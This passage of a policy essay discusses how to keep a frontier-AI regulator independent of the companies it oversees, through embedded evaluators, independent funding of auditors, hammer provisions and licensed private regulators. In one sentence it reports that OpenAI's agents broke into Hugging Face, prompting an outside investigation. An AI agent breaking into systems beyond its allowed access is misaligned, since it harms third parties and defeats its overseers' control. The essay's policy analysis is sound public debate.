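An agency depends less on companies' expertise if it can demand their models, test records and incident reports. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every nuclear power plant and limits how long they can stay at one site, so that they don't grow too close to its staff. An AI agency could similarly put evaluators inside frontier firms. They would learn about tests that a company had chosen not to run, which a written request would reveal only if the agency already knew what to ask for. But there are so few frontier firms that rotation would soon return some evaluators to firms where they had already befriended the staff.

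Giving the government's testing centre access to AI models doesn't by itself inform the public, so Congress could also require the centre to publish a summary of each evaluation within, say, 60 days. The summary would leave out details that would help criminals, and a few congressional committees would receive the full report. Congress has sometimes ordered agencies to send it information without clearing that information with the White House first. The president could fire a director who obeyed such a law, but officials who suppressed a report would be breaking the law.

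Whistleblowers can reveal what a company hides from inspectors. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in large cases. The same percentages wouldn't work well under California's AI law, because 30 percent of its maximum fine is only $300,000. An AI researcher may lose shares worth millions by speaking out, so protection from dismissal is not enough. Adequate rewards would require larger fines or a separate fund, though large rewards might attract weak or malicious complaints.

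Outside evaluators could check the agency as well as the company, but their work needs funding. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paid for the roughly $400,000 worth of AI computing that the independent evaluator METR used to investigate (Stan 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). That doesn't mean METR was lenient, and the inquiry needed OpenAI's help anyway. But a company that can choose whether to pay can discourage an investigation it doesn't want, which is partly why Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding. A law could also require developers to supply computing to any evaluator the agency picks.

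There is good experimental evidence for changing who pays auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists arranged for a randomly selected group of factories to get randomly assigned auditors. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. They were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied with the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. AI testing is much less standardised than measuring smoke, so rechecking it would be harder, but the basic conflict of interest is the same.

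Using several evaluators helps most when they work differently. If three evaluators each have a 30 percent chance of missing a danger, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it about 3 percent of the time. If they all rely on the same test supplied by the company, that could rise to as much as 30 percent.

Agencies also need someone to answer industry's technical arguments. The closing chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book (available on the Tobin Project website) lists programmes that represent consumers before regulators, and "devil's advocates" who argue against their own agency's thinking. Most American states already fund an office to represent households when a utility wants to raise its prices. A similar office for AI, with 20 experts at $250,000 each, would cost $5 million a year. Its staff could read 2,000 pages of test results that a small university lab would have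 to ignore. However, they would need access to confidential data, and whoever appointed the head of the office could choose someone who rarely objected.

### Promotion, fees and the courts

Ending a regulator's duty to promote its industry removes an obvious conflict of interest, but the old attitudes can remain. When Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission inherited its regulatory staff. Five years later, the presidential commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident found that the promotional outlook still influenced the agency. Congress also removed most of the Federal Aviation Administration's duty to promote aviation in 1996, two decades before the FAA certified the 737 MAX.

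The US testing centre both helps AI companies and looks for dangers in their models. Separating the two jobs might make its findings more credible, but companies currently give the centre access to their models voluntarily, partly because it is useful to them. Congress would have to make access compulsory when the jobs were separated, or the new regulator might have no models to test.

A fee on AI companies could pay for the regulator without a yearly fight over its budget. Kruly (2018), in *Self-Funding and Agency Independence*, found that self-funded agencies are unusually free from Congress and, as a group, from direct presidential control. The law should fix the fee, since companies that can renegotiate it may ask for something in return. For example, drug companies negotiate their fees with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every five years, and the agreements include deadlines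 for reviewing drugs. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their data.

Courts can also force an agency to act in the public's interest. According to the Niskanen Center, liberal lawyers in the 1960s and 1970s came to believe that intensive court review was needed to stop powerful groups from winning favours. But companies can sue too, and they usually have more money to do it. An agency that expects only a frontier AI firm to sue has a reason to write a weaker rule.

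Suing an agency over a weak AI rule is harder than suing over a strict one. A company challenging a strict rule can point to its costs, but a member of the public challenging a weak one has to show a concrete injury, and a court may not accept that a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe qualifies. Suing over a failure to act is also difficult because American courts generally let agencies decide whom to pursue, though they are more willing to intervene when a statute sets a clear duty or deadline. In 2007 the Supreme Court let Massachusetts challenge the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from cars.

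Congress can make an agency's inaction bad for industry without involving a court. Tai's *Harnessing Industry Influence* (2019) discusses "hammer" provisions, which automatically impose a strict rule if an agency misses a deadline. In 1984 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set standards for treating hazardous waste, and barred companies from burying any type of untreated waste that still had no standard by May 1990. This gave the companies a reason to want the standards finished on time.

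An AI law could similarly ban the release of models above a certain size until the agency had published a test for them. Under the proposed framework that the Institute for Security and Technology criticised, developers may go ahead if the testing centre misses its deadline, so companies gain from delay. Such a ban would reverse this incentive, but it might also push the agency to accept a poor test to finish in time.

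### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose moving much of the work to licensed private companies. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be one of the companies under regulation. Their system has four steps:

1. The government chooses an outcome, such as high confidence that terrorists can't use a model to help make certain toxins.
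2. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve this outcome.
3. Every AI developer has to hire a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and can switch.
4. The government audits the regulators and can suspend or revoke their licences.

Private regulators could pay industry salaries and would have a commercial reason to invent better tests, while elected governments would still decide what the tests had to achieve. Competing regulators might also expose one another's cheating. Hadfield and Clark add that a government might need to supervise only five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. This advantage disappears for frontier AI, where there may be only five to eight companies. Hadfield and Clark accept that competition could fail if a market has only two or three developers.

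The obvious objection is that AI developers will hire the most lenient regulator. Something similar happened in American banking, where lenders could change regulators by changing their type of charter. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and was funded by fees from the firms it supervised. Another of those firms, Washington Mutual, provided more than a tenth of the office's revenue and failed in 2008. Congress later abolished the office. Hadfield and Clark themselves cite the credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight when they misjudged mortgage investments before the financial crisis.

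Supporters of licensing competing regulators answer that the regulators would compete on price and convenience but not on safety, because any regulator that missed the government's target would lose its licence. This could work for self-driving cars, since crashes are common enough to count, but catastrophes are too rare. Suppose one regulator's developers have a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster each year, and another's have a 1 in 1,000 chance. The chance of having no disasters in ten years is about 90 percent for the first group and 99 percent for the second, so the government would probably see no difference between them.

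A better check would be for the government to hide a dangerous capability in a model, give the model to each regulator, and see which ones find the capability. Hadfield and Clark suggest similar stress tests for regulators of drones. But the government would need skilled staff to build such a model, and Hadfield and Clark admit that their system reduces the need for public experts without removing it.

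Payment could help as well. In the model by Bova and colleagues, the government pays private regulators but takes the money back if they miss unsafe behaviour. A regulator will invest in good tests if

g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²)

Here g is the payment for each developer, r_l − r_h is the profit a regulator gives up by testing well, and p_l is the chance that a regulator that tests poorly still catches an unsafe developer. The formula squares p_l because the regulator keeps the money only if it catches both of two unsafe competitors. If good testing costs an extra $10 million and poor testing never works, the payment has to exceed $10 million. If poor testing catches half of unsafe developers, the payment has to exceed about $13.3 million. The formula assumes that the government eventually finds out what the regulator missed, so a weak government would have trouble using this scheme too.

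Laws and bills so far use only parts of this idea. CIO Dive reported that Governor Newsom signed two California bills in September 2026, one on how outside organisations can verify AI systems and another creating a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by the advocacy group Fathom, describes a voluntary model in which AI companies that take part get legal clarity in return. A reckless developer could therefore stay out. Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor and give it all the material it needs. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the Obernolte-Trahan draft would have required the federal government to license such auditors.

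OpenAI has also endorsed a federal measure that would require independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Legislators should check who would choose the auditor and what would happen after a bad result, though a company's support for a rule doesn't show that the rule is weak.

Private regulation might also discourage governments from building their own expertise. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) takes this danger seriously but points out that private and public regulation can support each other, since private bodies often work better when the government might step in. The threat of government intervention is credible only if the government keeps enough experts to intervene.

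### What insulation gives up

Insulating an agency from politicians can protect it from a senator who is helping a donor, but also from one who thinks the agency has become too friendly with industry. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which sided with Citibank over late fees, gets its money from the banks it supervises and doesn't need Congress to approve its budget. In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress restricted the agency's power to override state consumer laws, a correction that more insulation would have made harder.

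Whether insulating an AI agency from legislators helps depends on which of them would be stricter. If the agency's officials would accept a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of disaster and a committee chair with industry donors would accept 1 in 100, insulation protects the public. If the officials are more lenient, insulation stops the committee from correcting them. Legislators can't know which will be stricter in ten years, when both the officials and the committee will have changed.

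Congress can give up its own control over an agency's budget, but after *Slaughter* it can't stop the president from firing the heads of most agencies. Self-funding would reduce Congress's leverage over an AI regulator but not the president's, so a company with an ally in the White House would face one less obstacle. Guaranteeing a minimum budget for five years at a time might be a reasonable compromise. The agency could plan ahead and hire good people, and legislators would still have regular opportunities to ask why it had approved a dangerous model.

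Congress could also insulate only the testers and leave elected politicians to set the acceptable level of risk, much as Britain's government sets the inflation target for its central bank. The two jobs can't be completely separated, because a tester who stops looking after a week in effect accepts the risk of whatever a second week would have found. If the testers published how long they looked and what they didn't try, politicians and outside experts could at least object to those choices.
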